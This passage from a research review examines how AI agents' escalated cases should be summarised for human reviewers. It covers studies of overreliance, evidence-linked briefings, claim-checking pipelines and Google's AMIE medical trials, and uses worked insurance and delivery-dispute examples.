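All of these estimates are rough because so few people took part. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report them as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. A g of about 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately worse or much better. For people's confidence in the wrong answers they accepted, g was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true increase could be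 negligible or very large. The interval for the time saved in catching errors included zero.

People made the annotations in the new display by hand. An automatic system might choose worse requirements and passages, so the display may have looked more useful than a real product would be. The researchers also followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

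Participants praised the display's list of assumptions, and two people in the second study used it to find errors. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found, and which sources it had never opened. A briefing for the insurance claim could meet both requests in one line: "Not established: when the father first became ill."

### Looking things up, and feeling informed

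*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit, but for an easier task. Eight people answered questions about an agent's work, such as how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. The agent had either trained an image classifier or tried to improve the instructions for a medical question-answering system. Each participant examined one record in AgentGUI, which shows the agent's reasoning, actions and files in separate views, and another in the agent's standard dashboard.

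Participants took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. Without one score of 50%, the dashboard's average would have been about 84%. Both displays offered the same categories of information, so the way they arranged it probably explains the difference in results.

But the participants knew what to look for, and the quiz included guidance on where to find it. A claims handler with a display like this could quickly find out when the customer cancelled. The difficulty in the insurance claim is realising that the cancellation date is worth checking. AgentGUI's study did not test that, and its participants did not have to decide whether the agent had done its work properly.

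In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied researchers returning to work an agent had done while they were away. Each of 14 participants supplied two research questions, and an agent spent an average of 84 minutes on each. Each run produced an average of about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants reviewed one run in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a document viewer, and the other in Atlas, which adds a branching diagram of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out.

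Both the ordinary workspace and Atlas included the full transcript, which mentioned the directions the agent had abandoned. Participants still struggled to find those directions in the ordinary workspace. Their median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 3.8 in the ordinary workspace and 6.0 in Atlas, and 13 of the 14 participants reported a lower workload with Atlas. However, three found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary workspace.

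After the experiment, six participants used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One of them concluded from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had worked, then saw in the diagram that the agent had never obtained the right dataset. This is only one case, but it shows that a second view of the same work can expose a misleading summary.

| Study | People | Measure | Original display | New display |
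|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 | Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Factual questions answered correctly | 80% | 93% |
| Suh and colleagues | 14 | Median self-rated understanding of the agent's decisions | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The improvement was smallest in the study that measured judgement. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings do not establish that verification or research improved. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports that caution, because people felt surer of their decisions without catching more errors. An operator who tests a briefing by asking reviewers whether they like it could easily choose one that makes them overconfident.

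### Overreliance and how to reduce it

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong when the reviewer could have found the error. Researchers can measure it by planting errors in drafts and counting how many reviewers miss. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors used AI drafts to help them reply to 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

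In this study, doctors carried out the kind of authorisation review an AI agent might ask them to do. But it was a simulation, so mistakes could not hurt anybody. In practice, doctors may take more care with patients they know, or less care when they are busy and have many messages waiting.

One possible remedy is to have reviewers reach their own decision before they see the recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays with the help of an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer over the task. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it.

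Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several such "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept a suggestion. In the experiment, 199 people recruited online chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

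That last result is inconvenient for companies that sell software to professionals. It also fits the findings on confidence, because a display that feels helpful may let people stop thinking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest adding cognitive forcing to displays like theirs but have not tested it.

This remedy is more limited in a handoff. The radiologists could form an opinion from the X-ray, but a claims handler who has not read the transcript needs the briefing first, and its choice of facts can influence the handler even if it hides the recommendation. The system could show the facts and open questions first, ask for a provisional decision with a one-line reason, and only then reveal the agent's recommendation. The one-line reason would partly replace the spoken summary in I-PASS. The delay would be worth it for a large insurance claim but probably not for a $20 refund.

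Reviewers may also do better if they know where to look. An instruction to "check carefully" applies equally to every line of a briefing, and a reviewer with ten minutes can't check them all. A line such as "The customer changed this date at turn 31" points the reviewer to one passage. But reviewers may then check only what the briefing flags. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants often checked the arithmetic or compared the text with a screenshot, and missed an error elsewhere.

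### The missing trial

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned professionals to decide the same cases from either a transcript or a structured briefing. The I-PASS studies tested a whole training programme, and the experiments with AI agents compared displays that all gave access to the full record. Doctors reviewed summaries from Google's medical system AMIE in one study, but that study compared the AI's consultations with those of human clinicians. An operator who replaces transcripts with briefings is therefore relying on indirect evidence.

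A suitable trial would randomly assign reviewers to three arms. The first would get the transcript, the second a structured briefing, and the third the same briefing with links to the passages behind each statement. The reviewers should be people who make these decisions at work, such as claims handlers for insurance claims, and they should have about as much time as on an ordinary day. With unlimited time, those given the transcript would probably read all of it, and the trial would miss the main reason for writing briefings, which is that reviewers lack the time to read the whole transcript.

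Reviewers in all three arms need access to the same facts. Otherwise the briefing could lead to better decisions just because its author had seen more information. For the insurance claim, the organisers could give every reviewer the tour operator's booking record as a separate document, or run another comparison to measure how much the extra information helps.

Before the trial, a panel of experienced professionals would agree on the right decision in each case. The possible decisions have to include waiting. In the insurance claim, the right decision is to question the customer before paying or refusing. If reviewers could choose only "pay" or "refuse", the trial would count a good handler as wrong.

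Some cases should contain planted errors. Some errors would be mistakes the agent made during the conversation, such as misreading the policy, which would appear in all three arms. Others would appear only in the briefing, such as a wrong date or the omission of a customer's request not to contact her father. Many cases should contain no errors, because reviewers can also do harm by rejecting sound work.

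Whether briefings or transcripts lead to better decisions could depend on how many briefings are faulty. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time with an accurate briefing, 50% with a faulty one, and 80% with the transcript. If 10% of briefings are faulty, reviewers with briefings will be right 86% of the time, which is better than with the transcript. If 30% are faulty, they will be right 78% of the time, which is worse. The researchers should therefore report results for accurate and faulty briefings separately, so that each operator can weight them by its own system's error rate.

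The third arm would show whether links protect reviewers from faulty briefings. The software should record which links reviewers open, since a link can't help them catch a mistake if they don't follow it. Researchers should also record the time per case, reviewers' follow-up questions and their confidence in each decision. If the linked briefing made reviewers more confident but no more accurate, the result would match what Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found.

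Such a trial would have to be much larger than the experiments so far. Suppose reviewers decide 70% of cases correctly with one kind of record and 80% with another. The number of independent reviews needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ (0.80 − 0.70)² ≈ 290.

The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of finding a real one. The middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect, so detecting a smaller difference takes many more reviews. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would require about 1,250 reviews in each arm. The third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 48 reviews for each display.

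The figure of 290 reviews per arm assumes that the reviews are independent, which would require a different person for each one, because a careful handler tends to be careful every time. To correct for this when people review several cases, researchers multiply the number of reviews by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If each person reviews ten cases and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The trial then needs about 550 reviews from 55 people in each arm, or 165 people across the three arms.

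Comparing every arm with every other arm also means running three tests, which raises the chance of a false positive. Correcting for this with a stricter threshold raises the basic figure from 290 to about 390 independent reviews in each arm. With ten cases per person and the same ρ, that means about 74 people in each arm, or 222 in total. A large insurer could find that many claims handlers among its own staff, but recruiting 222 doctors or lawyers for half a day would cost far more.

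## What should every case summary contain, and how is it made?

An invented case of a disputed delivery can illustrate what a briefing needs in most kinds of work. A customer of an online shop writes on Thursday 5 March that her $480 coffee machine never came. The carrier's tracking record lists it as delivered on Tuesday at 14:12. The shop's AI agent may approve refunds only up to $200, so it passes the case to the claims team. A claims handler has to choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal.

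### The eight fields

| Field | What it holds | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | The question the reviewer must answer, and by when | The reviewer has to guess what to decide, or answers too late |
| Reason for escalation | The rule, conflict or lack of authority that stopped the agent | The reviewer repeats the agent's work or misses the problem it found |
| Facts with sources | Each relevant fact, where it came from and when | A customer's recollection passes for a verified record |
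| Open points | What is unknown, contradicted or never asked | The reviewer takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong |
| Assumptions | What the agent took for granted | A guess turns into a fact |
| Actions and promises | What the agent changed, requested and told the user | The company pays twice or breaks its word |
| Options and recommendation | The possible decisions, and the one the agent proposes | The reviewer considers only the agent's choice |
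| Permissions and next owner | Who may decide, and who acts next | Someone approves without authority, or nobody acts |

The summary should label each kind of open point separately because each calls for a different next step. If the customer and the carrier contradict each other, the handler needs further evidence. If the agent asked a question and got no answer, the handler can follow up or decide without it. If nobody asked the question, one message to the customer may settle the case.

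A blank field could mean any of these, or that the writer forgot to fill it in. Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions*, tested language models that write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The models' notes were more complete than the reference notes supplied with the conversations, partly because the models' notes marked information missing from the conversation. A briefing can likewise mark missing information as "not asked" or "requested, no reply".

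A case summary also needs a separate place for weak evidence. *ATRIA* (2026) describes a system that drafts reports on electrical recordings of the heart. Its template lists weak findings under "Caveats", apart from the main findings, and attaches the recording. In the delivery case, the agent assumed that the customer lives at the address on the order. If that address is old, the carrier and the customer could both be right.

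### From the record to a draft

The software first copies the transcript, the action log and any documents as they stand at one moment, and labels the copy with the time and a version number. Without this copy, the model that writes the briefing and the model that checks it may work from different records, because the customer can keep typing and the carrier can update its tracking page.

In CHAP, the draft protocol for work shared by people and agents, an agent's output can cite the result of a tool call by its hash. The hash is a short code calculated from the result's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. Shahid and colleagues recommend citing results this way so that an auditor can later verify what the agent relied on.

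If new information arrives after the freeze, the software should flag it at the top of the briefing and redo the affected fields. *ATRIA*'s review program can likewise run again when a follow-up changes the material. If a lookup failed, the briefing should list that record as missing.

Next, a model extracts the facts into a fixed schema, which is a list of permitted types of fact, each with a value, a source and a time. Bishop and colleagues did this with the log of their medicine-delivery game and the players' written reports. Their software labelled each fact as confirmed by both sources, found in only one, or in conflict, and kept both versions of any conflicting fact. It also removed facts that later events had made out of date, such as a patient's need for a medicine the patient had since received.

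With GPT-4.1 mini, this method reduced the estimated search effort caused by false information to a median of 46 units, compared with 180 when the same model wrote the report in one step. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, writing the report in one step worked at least as well. The gain in accuracy may therefore disappear with better models, but a list of labelled facts still lets a person inspect each conflict.

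Extraction goes wrong when the software treats a conflict as an update. "Delivered" replaces "out for delivery" because both entries come from the carrier and "delivered" is later. The customer's message is later still, but the customer is disputing the carrier's record, so the message doesn't replace it. When the software can't determine whether a statement is an update or a conflict, it should keep both statements and list a conflict. A fact that fits none of the permitted types should go into a free-text field with its source.

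Each fact then gets an evidence link, a pointer to the passage, document or logged action behind it. A program can easily check that a quotation appears in the source, but a genuine quotation may support only part of the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and quote the guidelines to support each claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model, GPT-5-mini, fully supported 78.3% of its claims.

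The researchers then searched the guideline sections again for better quotations, and Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%. Many of its claims were evidently sound, but it had quoted too little or the wrong passage. When a quotation only weakly supports a claim, the system should search the record again, and narrow or delete the claim if it still finds no adequate passage.

No single passage can support a claim that something never came up in the conversation, such as that the agent never asked who else was at home on Tuesday. The link for such a claim can only point to a search of the whole transcript, and the briefing should label it as a search.

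### Checking the claims

A separate model checks the draft by splitting it into single claims and comparing each with the transcript and the log. The standard for accepting a claim can be strict or loose. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) uses a strict one, which requires the checking model to compare every detail, including negations, dates, quantities and qualifiers, to reject claims that are merely plausible, and to return an exact quotation for each claim it accepts.

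*Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues for a looser standard in medical notes, because a literal check rejects valid clinical language. Under its rules, "throat irritation" in the source supports "pharyngeal sensitivity" in the note, and normal vital signs support "hemodynamically stable". For a general briefing, the check can accept the first change because it only rewords a fact. The second is an inference, which belongs under assumptions unless the reviewer's profession treats it as routine.

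This is the draft for the disputed delivery, with the result of a strict check:

| Field | Draft entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and deadline | Refund, replace or refuse? Answer due Friday 6 March, 5 p.m. | Turn 14 |
| Reason for escalation | $480 is above the agent's $200 limit, and the carrier's record conflicts with the customer's account | Refund policy; tracking record; turn 2 |
| Facts | Carrier: delivered Tuesday 3 March, 14:12. Customer: nothing came, and she was home "pretty much all afternoon" | Tracking record; turn 2 |
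| Facts | **REJECTED:** None of the neighbours has the parcel | Turn 9: "I asked next door and they haven't got it" |
| Open points | Contradicted: whether the parcel arrived. No reply yet: the van's location at 14:12. Never asked: whether anyone else was at home | Tracking record and turn 2; log, Thursday 10:20; search of whole transcript |
| Assumptions | The customer lives at the address on the order | Order record; not confirmed with her |
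| Actions and promises | Asked the carrier for the van's location. Promised an answer by Friday, 5 p.m. No refund or replacement so far | Log, Thursday 10:20; turn 14; full log |
| Options and recommendation | Refund, replace, refuse or wait. Proposed: ask who else was at home, and replace the machine if the carrier has not placed the van at her address by noon on Friday | Agent's proposal |
| Permissions and next owner | Claims handlers may approve up to $1,000. Owner: R. Hall, claims team | Staff rules; case assignment |

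The quotation behind the rejected claim is genuine, so a program that only matched words would accept the claim. But the customer asked only one household, and the draft referred to all the neighbours. The corrected entry is "The neighbours on one side do not have the parcel (customer, turn 9)". The difference matters because the driver may have left the machine with the neighbours on the other side.

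To catch omissions, the system also has to look in the briefing for each important fact in the record.

After a rejection, the system should rewrite as little as possible. Fatehi and colleagues had the model revise only the sections where the checkers found a fault, and copied the rest unchanged. When a small model rewrote the whole note, it sometimes fixed one section and damaged another, even when instructed to leave the good sections alone. *AgenticSum* (2026) goes further and revises only the weakly supported passages. It keeps a record of what it flagged and changed, which a reviewer could inspect later.

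In Fatehi and colleagues' test on 250 synthetic consultations, 26.8% of the first drafts by the small model Gemma 3 4B passed the checks, and 75.2% of its notes passed after up to two revisions. GPT-4.1's pass rate rose from 74.8% to 98.4%. The system sent the small model's 62 remaining failures to GPT-4.1, which produced an acceptable note for all but one.

These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the checkers that accepted the notes had also identified what the models should revise. Only 32.4% of the reference notes passed, mainly because they left out more than the checkers allowed. Fatehi and colleagues acknowledge that a pass shows only that a note meets the checkers' criteria, not that it is clinically correct.

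A note-writing system can discard a note that keeps failing its checks, but an escalated case still has to reach a person. After the last failed revision, the software should remove the unsupported claims, mark the affected fields as unchecked, list the transcript turns to read for those fields, and send the briefing on time. If the checker isn't working, the reviewer should get the transcript and the log, with a notice that no checked briefing exists.

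### Corrections and release

If the customer is still available, the system can show her the facts it attributes to her and ask for corrections. She might answer that her brother was also at home on Tuesday, which checking the summary against the record could not have revealed. Bishop and colleagues suggest a similar step for handovers between people, in which the person leaving corrects discrepancies before the report is final, but they have not tested it.

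The customer shouldn't see the whole briefing, because it may contain a suspicion of fraud, another person's details or an unapproved recommendation. Any correction she makes should appear beside her original statement with its own timestamp. If she doesn't reply within a set time, the briefing goes out marked "not confirmed by the customer".

When the briefing is released, the software sends it to the named owner and stores the exact version that person sees. If the case passes to a deputy, the deputy gets the same version.

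### Fields, narrative and length

Fixed fields make gaps visible, but they break up a story and leave out anything their designer did not foresee. In Bishop and colleagues' game, on average, 35% of the clauses in the players' reports contained advice and experience, such as dealing with one patient at a time. The software had no type for this knowledge and mostly left it out.

Manning's *Conversational summarization for smooth handoff* recommends adding one or two sentences beside the fields. These can connect the events by giving their order, which the fields do not. For the delivery, they might be: "The customer contacted us two days after the recorded delivery. She had already asked next door."

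Bishop and colleagues also compared two lengths of report built from the same facts. The exhaustive version included a median of 68% of the available facts, and the selective version, limited to outstanding tasks, included 52%. The researchers estimated that both would save a successor about the same amount of searching, but that the selective version would save about 70% more per unit of text.

The opposite policy makes sense when a missing item does more harm than an unnecessary one. The agent in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) collects evidence of the practical impact of scholars' work. It proposes many findings so that the reviewer, who accepts, edits or rejects each one, rarely has to add any. This suits someone compiling a dossier, but a claims handler with a dozen cases would soon tire of rejecting irrelevant facts.

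One screen is a sensible limit for a case like the delivery. A 300-word briefing takes about 75 seconds to read at average speed. If the briefing is too long, the writer should first cut routine steps, such as the questions the agent asked to confirm the customer's identity. The open points should stay, because the reviewer can't easily find them anywhere else.

### Where to put the recommendation

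The briefing should open with the decision the reviewer has to make. It is less clear whether the agent's proposed answer should also come early.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, others could explore the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Overall accuracy did not differ clearly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present. Knowledge of the task did not protect them from this shift. People who explored the evidence needed about as much of it as the control group, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

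In the delivery case, a handler with a lowered standard might accept "replace" on evidence that would not otherwise have persuaded her. Time pressure could make this worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI's estimate moved their own about halfway towards it on average, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

One remedy is to ask the professional for a provisional decision before showing the AI's opinion, which *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls "delayed prediction". The best trial comparing the two orders offers little support for it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw it before scored 85% and those who saw it after scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.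 On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

One explanation is that the AI was very good at these cases. On its own it scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so being swayed by it did them little harm. In a handoff, the best place for the recommendation depends on why the agent stopped. If the agent lacked only the authority to act, its recommendation may be excellent, and putting it early saves time. If the evidence conflicts, as in the delivery case, the recommendation should come after the facts and open points.

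The professional's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues found signs that the AI leaned towards the doctor's answer when it was given that answer with the case, despite being told to analyse the case independently. A system that asks the handler for a provisional decision should therefore store the agent's recommendation first.

Showing the evidence first may not teach reviewers to judge better on their own either. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), 552 adults practised checking health claims, some with an AI that gave the answer first and some with one that gave the evidence first. About a week later, when they judged new claims without the AI's answers, the evidence-first group did no better than the answer-first group.

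### Confidence as a number or in words

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both forms with 208 people who checked factual claims. All participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. They used the verdict 63% of the time when the certainty was above 50%, and 47% when it was below. Some participants also read an explanation of why the AI was uncertain. This made no clear difference to how often they relied on the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

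The number seems to have influenced people, although the high-certainty and low-certainty claims also differed in content. That influence helps only if the number is reliable. Shahid and colleagues warn that confidence scores from different models may not be comparable, so "80%" could mean something different after a company changes its model.

The briefing should state the cause of the doubt in words rather than as a confidence score, unless the operator has calibrated the score for the same kind of case. A handler can see what would resolve the case from "The carrier has not sent the van's location", but not from "confidence: 62%".

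### One click from the evidence

A layered record has the briefing on top, the source passage for each claim one click below, and the full transcript, log and documents below that. Each link should open the correct passage and show the surrounding turns, because the turn before a quotation may change its meaning.

People often don't open evidence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users checked references more than users of the other systems tested, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They were still mostly satisfied. In Warren and colleagues' study, the evidence opened in the same window as the claim, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim they judged. They were there to check claims and had only two documents for each, so a busy handler would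 probably open fewer. But keeping the passage on the same screen takes little effort.

People check less when they are given a convincing explanation. In the same study, among people who could open the documents, 83% of those given no written explanation opened all of them, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. A briefing is also an explanation, so a well-written one may discourage the reviewer from checking the material behind it.

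Seeing the evidence may not change how people use the text. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) gave 26 researchers a display that matched each claim in an AI's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked unsupported claims and omissions. The researchers trusted the AI less than when they saw ordinary source citations, but they didn't edit its text more heavily. They had limited time, and some found the display cluttered.

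*FactReview* (2026) had a more encouraging result with a tool that linked its judgements to evidence. Reviewers of 36 scientific papers found an average of 9.4 problems per paper with the tool, compared with 5.6 when they worked alone, and spent 74.1% less time. The tool also looked for problems and ran the papers' code, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the links. For a briefing, this favours links that lead to a specific doubt, such as the rejected claim about the neighbours, over routine links on every sentence.

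Each person's access should depend on their task. R. Hall needs the briefing, the conversation and the log entries for this case. The carrier needs the tracking number and the address, but not the conversation. The customer can see her own statements and the promises made to her. An auditor may need every version and edit.

Zhu and colleagues propose giving different audiences different views of shared evidence, with each view disclosing what privacy rules have hidden. If Hall isn't allowed to open a document that the decision depends on, the briefing should say so and name someone who is. Otherwise Hall would have to approve a decision based on evidence that only the agent has seen.

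Personal details don't belong in a log from which nothing can be deleted. Shahid and colleagues advise keeping sensitive content in separate encrypted storage, with its own access and deletion rules, and putting only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. They acknowledge that CHAP does not fully solve confidentiality. The simplest protection is to collect less. For example, a handler who has a verified customer number doesn't need the customer's date of birth in the briefing.

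### Measuring quality

To measure how much a briefing leaves out, an experienced handler reads the full record of a sample case before seeing the briefing and lists the facts that could change the decision. If the list has 12 facts and the briefing contains 9, the briefing includes 75% of the material facts. The team should separately count cases in which a missing fact would have reversed the decision, because an average can hide them.

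Zhang and colleagues' "claim funnel" measures support and shows at which step claims fail. Suppose a briefing makes 20 claims. Nineteen have a link, 18 of those links lead to a genuine passage, and 15 of those passages support the whole claim. The share of supported claims is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Dividing by the 18 claims with genuine passages would give 83% and reward the writer for leaving weak claims without a link. A team also needs to measure how much of the case the briefing covers, since a briefing with three safe claims could score 100% for support and still omit most of the case.

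The software should record time on the briefing and time on the transcript separately, because reading time is hard to interpret. A median of 20 seconds for a 300-word briefing means that handlers are skimming, while a rise to five minutes may mean that they distrust the briefing and are reading the transcript.

Repeated questions are a more direct sign of a failed handoff. The team can count how often a reviewer asks the user for something already in the frozen record. If Hall asks the customer whether she has tried the neighbours, either the briefing left out turn 9 or Hall missed it. Deliberate repeats, such as confirming her identity before a payment, shouldn't count.

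Reviewers' edits can also help identify problems. CHAP can record what a reviewer changed and why, and whether the edit refined the agent's decision or replaced it. Many refinements suggest a problem with wording, and many replacements suggest one with judgement. But Shahid and colleagues caution that reviewers may be rushed or biased, so their edits may be wrong.

None of these figures measures whether the reviewer understood the case. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking the people who take over to explain the scope of the work, apply what they know and identify unresolved questions. Repeating the briefing back is weaker evidence, because a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it. In the delivery case, it would be enough to ask "What is still unknown?" and "What would you decide if the carrier says the van was at the house on the other side?" A handler who understood the case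 would send someone to ask that neighbour before paying for a second machine. A team could ask a sample of reviewers such questions each month and use the answers to improve the briefing. Zhu and colleagues warn that records of individual competence can become intrusive, so the team should not use the answers to score each handler.

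## What should a medical briefing contain?

Medicine has the most direct evidence on AI-written briefings, because researchers have tested them with the doctors who receive them. Two of the studies tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini language models. One used actors as patients and asked doctors to approve the AI's diagnosis and plan. The other took place in a working clinic, where patients chatted with AMIE before an appointment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded both studies, which used models that are now outdated.

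### How g-AMIE prepares a case

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), which interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. It may not suggest what illness a patient has or recommend a test, a drug or a change of habits. A doctor must approve any such advice first. This authorisation review usually happens after the patient has left the chat.

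Three AI agents divide the work. The dialogue agent interviews the patient in three phases. It begins with a general history, which covers the main complaint, other symptoms and earlier illnesses. Once it can list possible diagnoses, it asks questions that help tell them apart. Finally, it summarises what the patient said, asks whether the summary is right and invites any last questions.

The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual advice, up to three times. The researchers did not want to rely on instructions alone, because worried patients ask for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. Individual advice is hard even for people to identify. When three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations for it, their agreement was 80%.

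The third agent writes the briefing as a SOAP note, the format that Lawrence Weed introduced in the 1960s. It first writes the subjective and objective sections together from the transcript. It then writes the assessment and plan from the transcript and those two sections, so that the diagnosis should follow from the recorded facts. Finally, it uses the transcript and the whole note to draft a message to the patient in plain language.

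Writing the sections in this order can also carry an early mistake into later sections. In one case, the note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, a typical symptom of an inflamed gallbladder, and the assessment then treated that condition as less likely.

The software restricts the note to fixed fields. The subjective section has fields for the complaint, the history of the present illness, past illnesses, operations, medicines, allergies and social history. The objective section has fields for vital signs, examination findings and test results. If the transcript has nothing for a field, the agent enters "N/A", which, like a blank field, doesn't show whether the agent asked.

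The researchers designed the review screen with the help of ten doctors. All ten preferred the SOAP format and wanted access to the transcript. The finished screen shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The reviewer can edit the note and the message before either sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation.

### What doctors did with the cases

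Actors played the patient in each of 60 written cases three times, talking by text once to g-AMIE, once to an early-career doctor, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in many places treats patients under a doctor's supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians could not give advice, and they wrote their own notes and patient messages. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews. Independent doctors rated the results before and after the reviewers' edits.

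| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Danger-sign questions covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct, as graded by an AI | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Confabulation rate | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Patient messages accepted by the reviewer | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
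| Cases in which edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

The table is more useful for what it shows about the review than for comparing AI with clinicians. That comparison is unfair because the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors in particular are used to giving advice during a consultation.

Reviewers accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of 60 cases. They may have accepted some reluctantly, since they complained in later interviews that the screen offered only two choices, when they might have wanted to phone the patient, order a blood test or call an ambulance.

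Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That comparison spans two studies, and typing to a patient is slow, so the time saved over an ordinary appointment could be smaller. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer. Reviewers often shortened these notes, for example by deleting the reasons given for each possible diagnosis.

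The reviewers' edits did not reliably improve the cases. They raised the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and lowered it in 13 (21.7%). The independent doctors also judged that reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Part of this may be a statistical effect, because g-AMIE's diagnoses were already good and had more room to get worse than to improve. The reviewers also had no training in the task and may have understood the note's purpose differently from the raters. Even so, the result suggests that a doctor's approval is not proof that somebody has caught the errors.

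Reviewers did better with unsupported claims, which the study calls confabulations. Vedadi and colleagues examined the edits and found that reviewers were consistently able to correct these claims. Every reviewer had the transcript beside the note, which presumably helped, but the study can't show how much because no reviewer worked from the note alone or the transcript alone. Comparing g-AMIE with the clinicians doesn't show this either, because g-AMIE both asked the questions and wrote the notes.

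Patients can add important information when they check a summary. In one case, a 47-year-old woman had a burning pain in her stomach. When g-AMIE summarised the conversation and asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned for the first time that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. The note recommended an urgent examination with a camera.

But the summary had also left out the ibuprofen she took for headaches, and she did not point that out. Ibuprofen can cause stomach ulcers. The draft plan advised her to avoid spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, but not ibuprofen. The nurse practitioner or physician assistant who interviewed the same character asked about blood in her stools or vomit and learned that she had also had black, tarry stools. The summary g-AMIE gave her to check does not mention this second sign of bleeding.

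Patients are likely to add what worries them, but much less likely to notice that the note omits a medicine they don't know is important. Their approval therefore can't replace comparing the note with the transcript.

### AMIE in a working clinic

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with the clinician. A doctor watched every chat live and never had to stop one. The clinic had already excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, so the safety record applies to a fairly low-risk group.

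The clinicians were sent both the transcript and a summary, but delivery often failed. AMIE had no connection to the clinic's medical records, so research staff had to store each transcript securely and then email it. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits that took place, and in 16 of those surveys the clinician had not had the chance to read either document.

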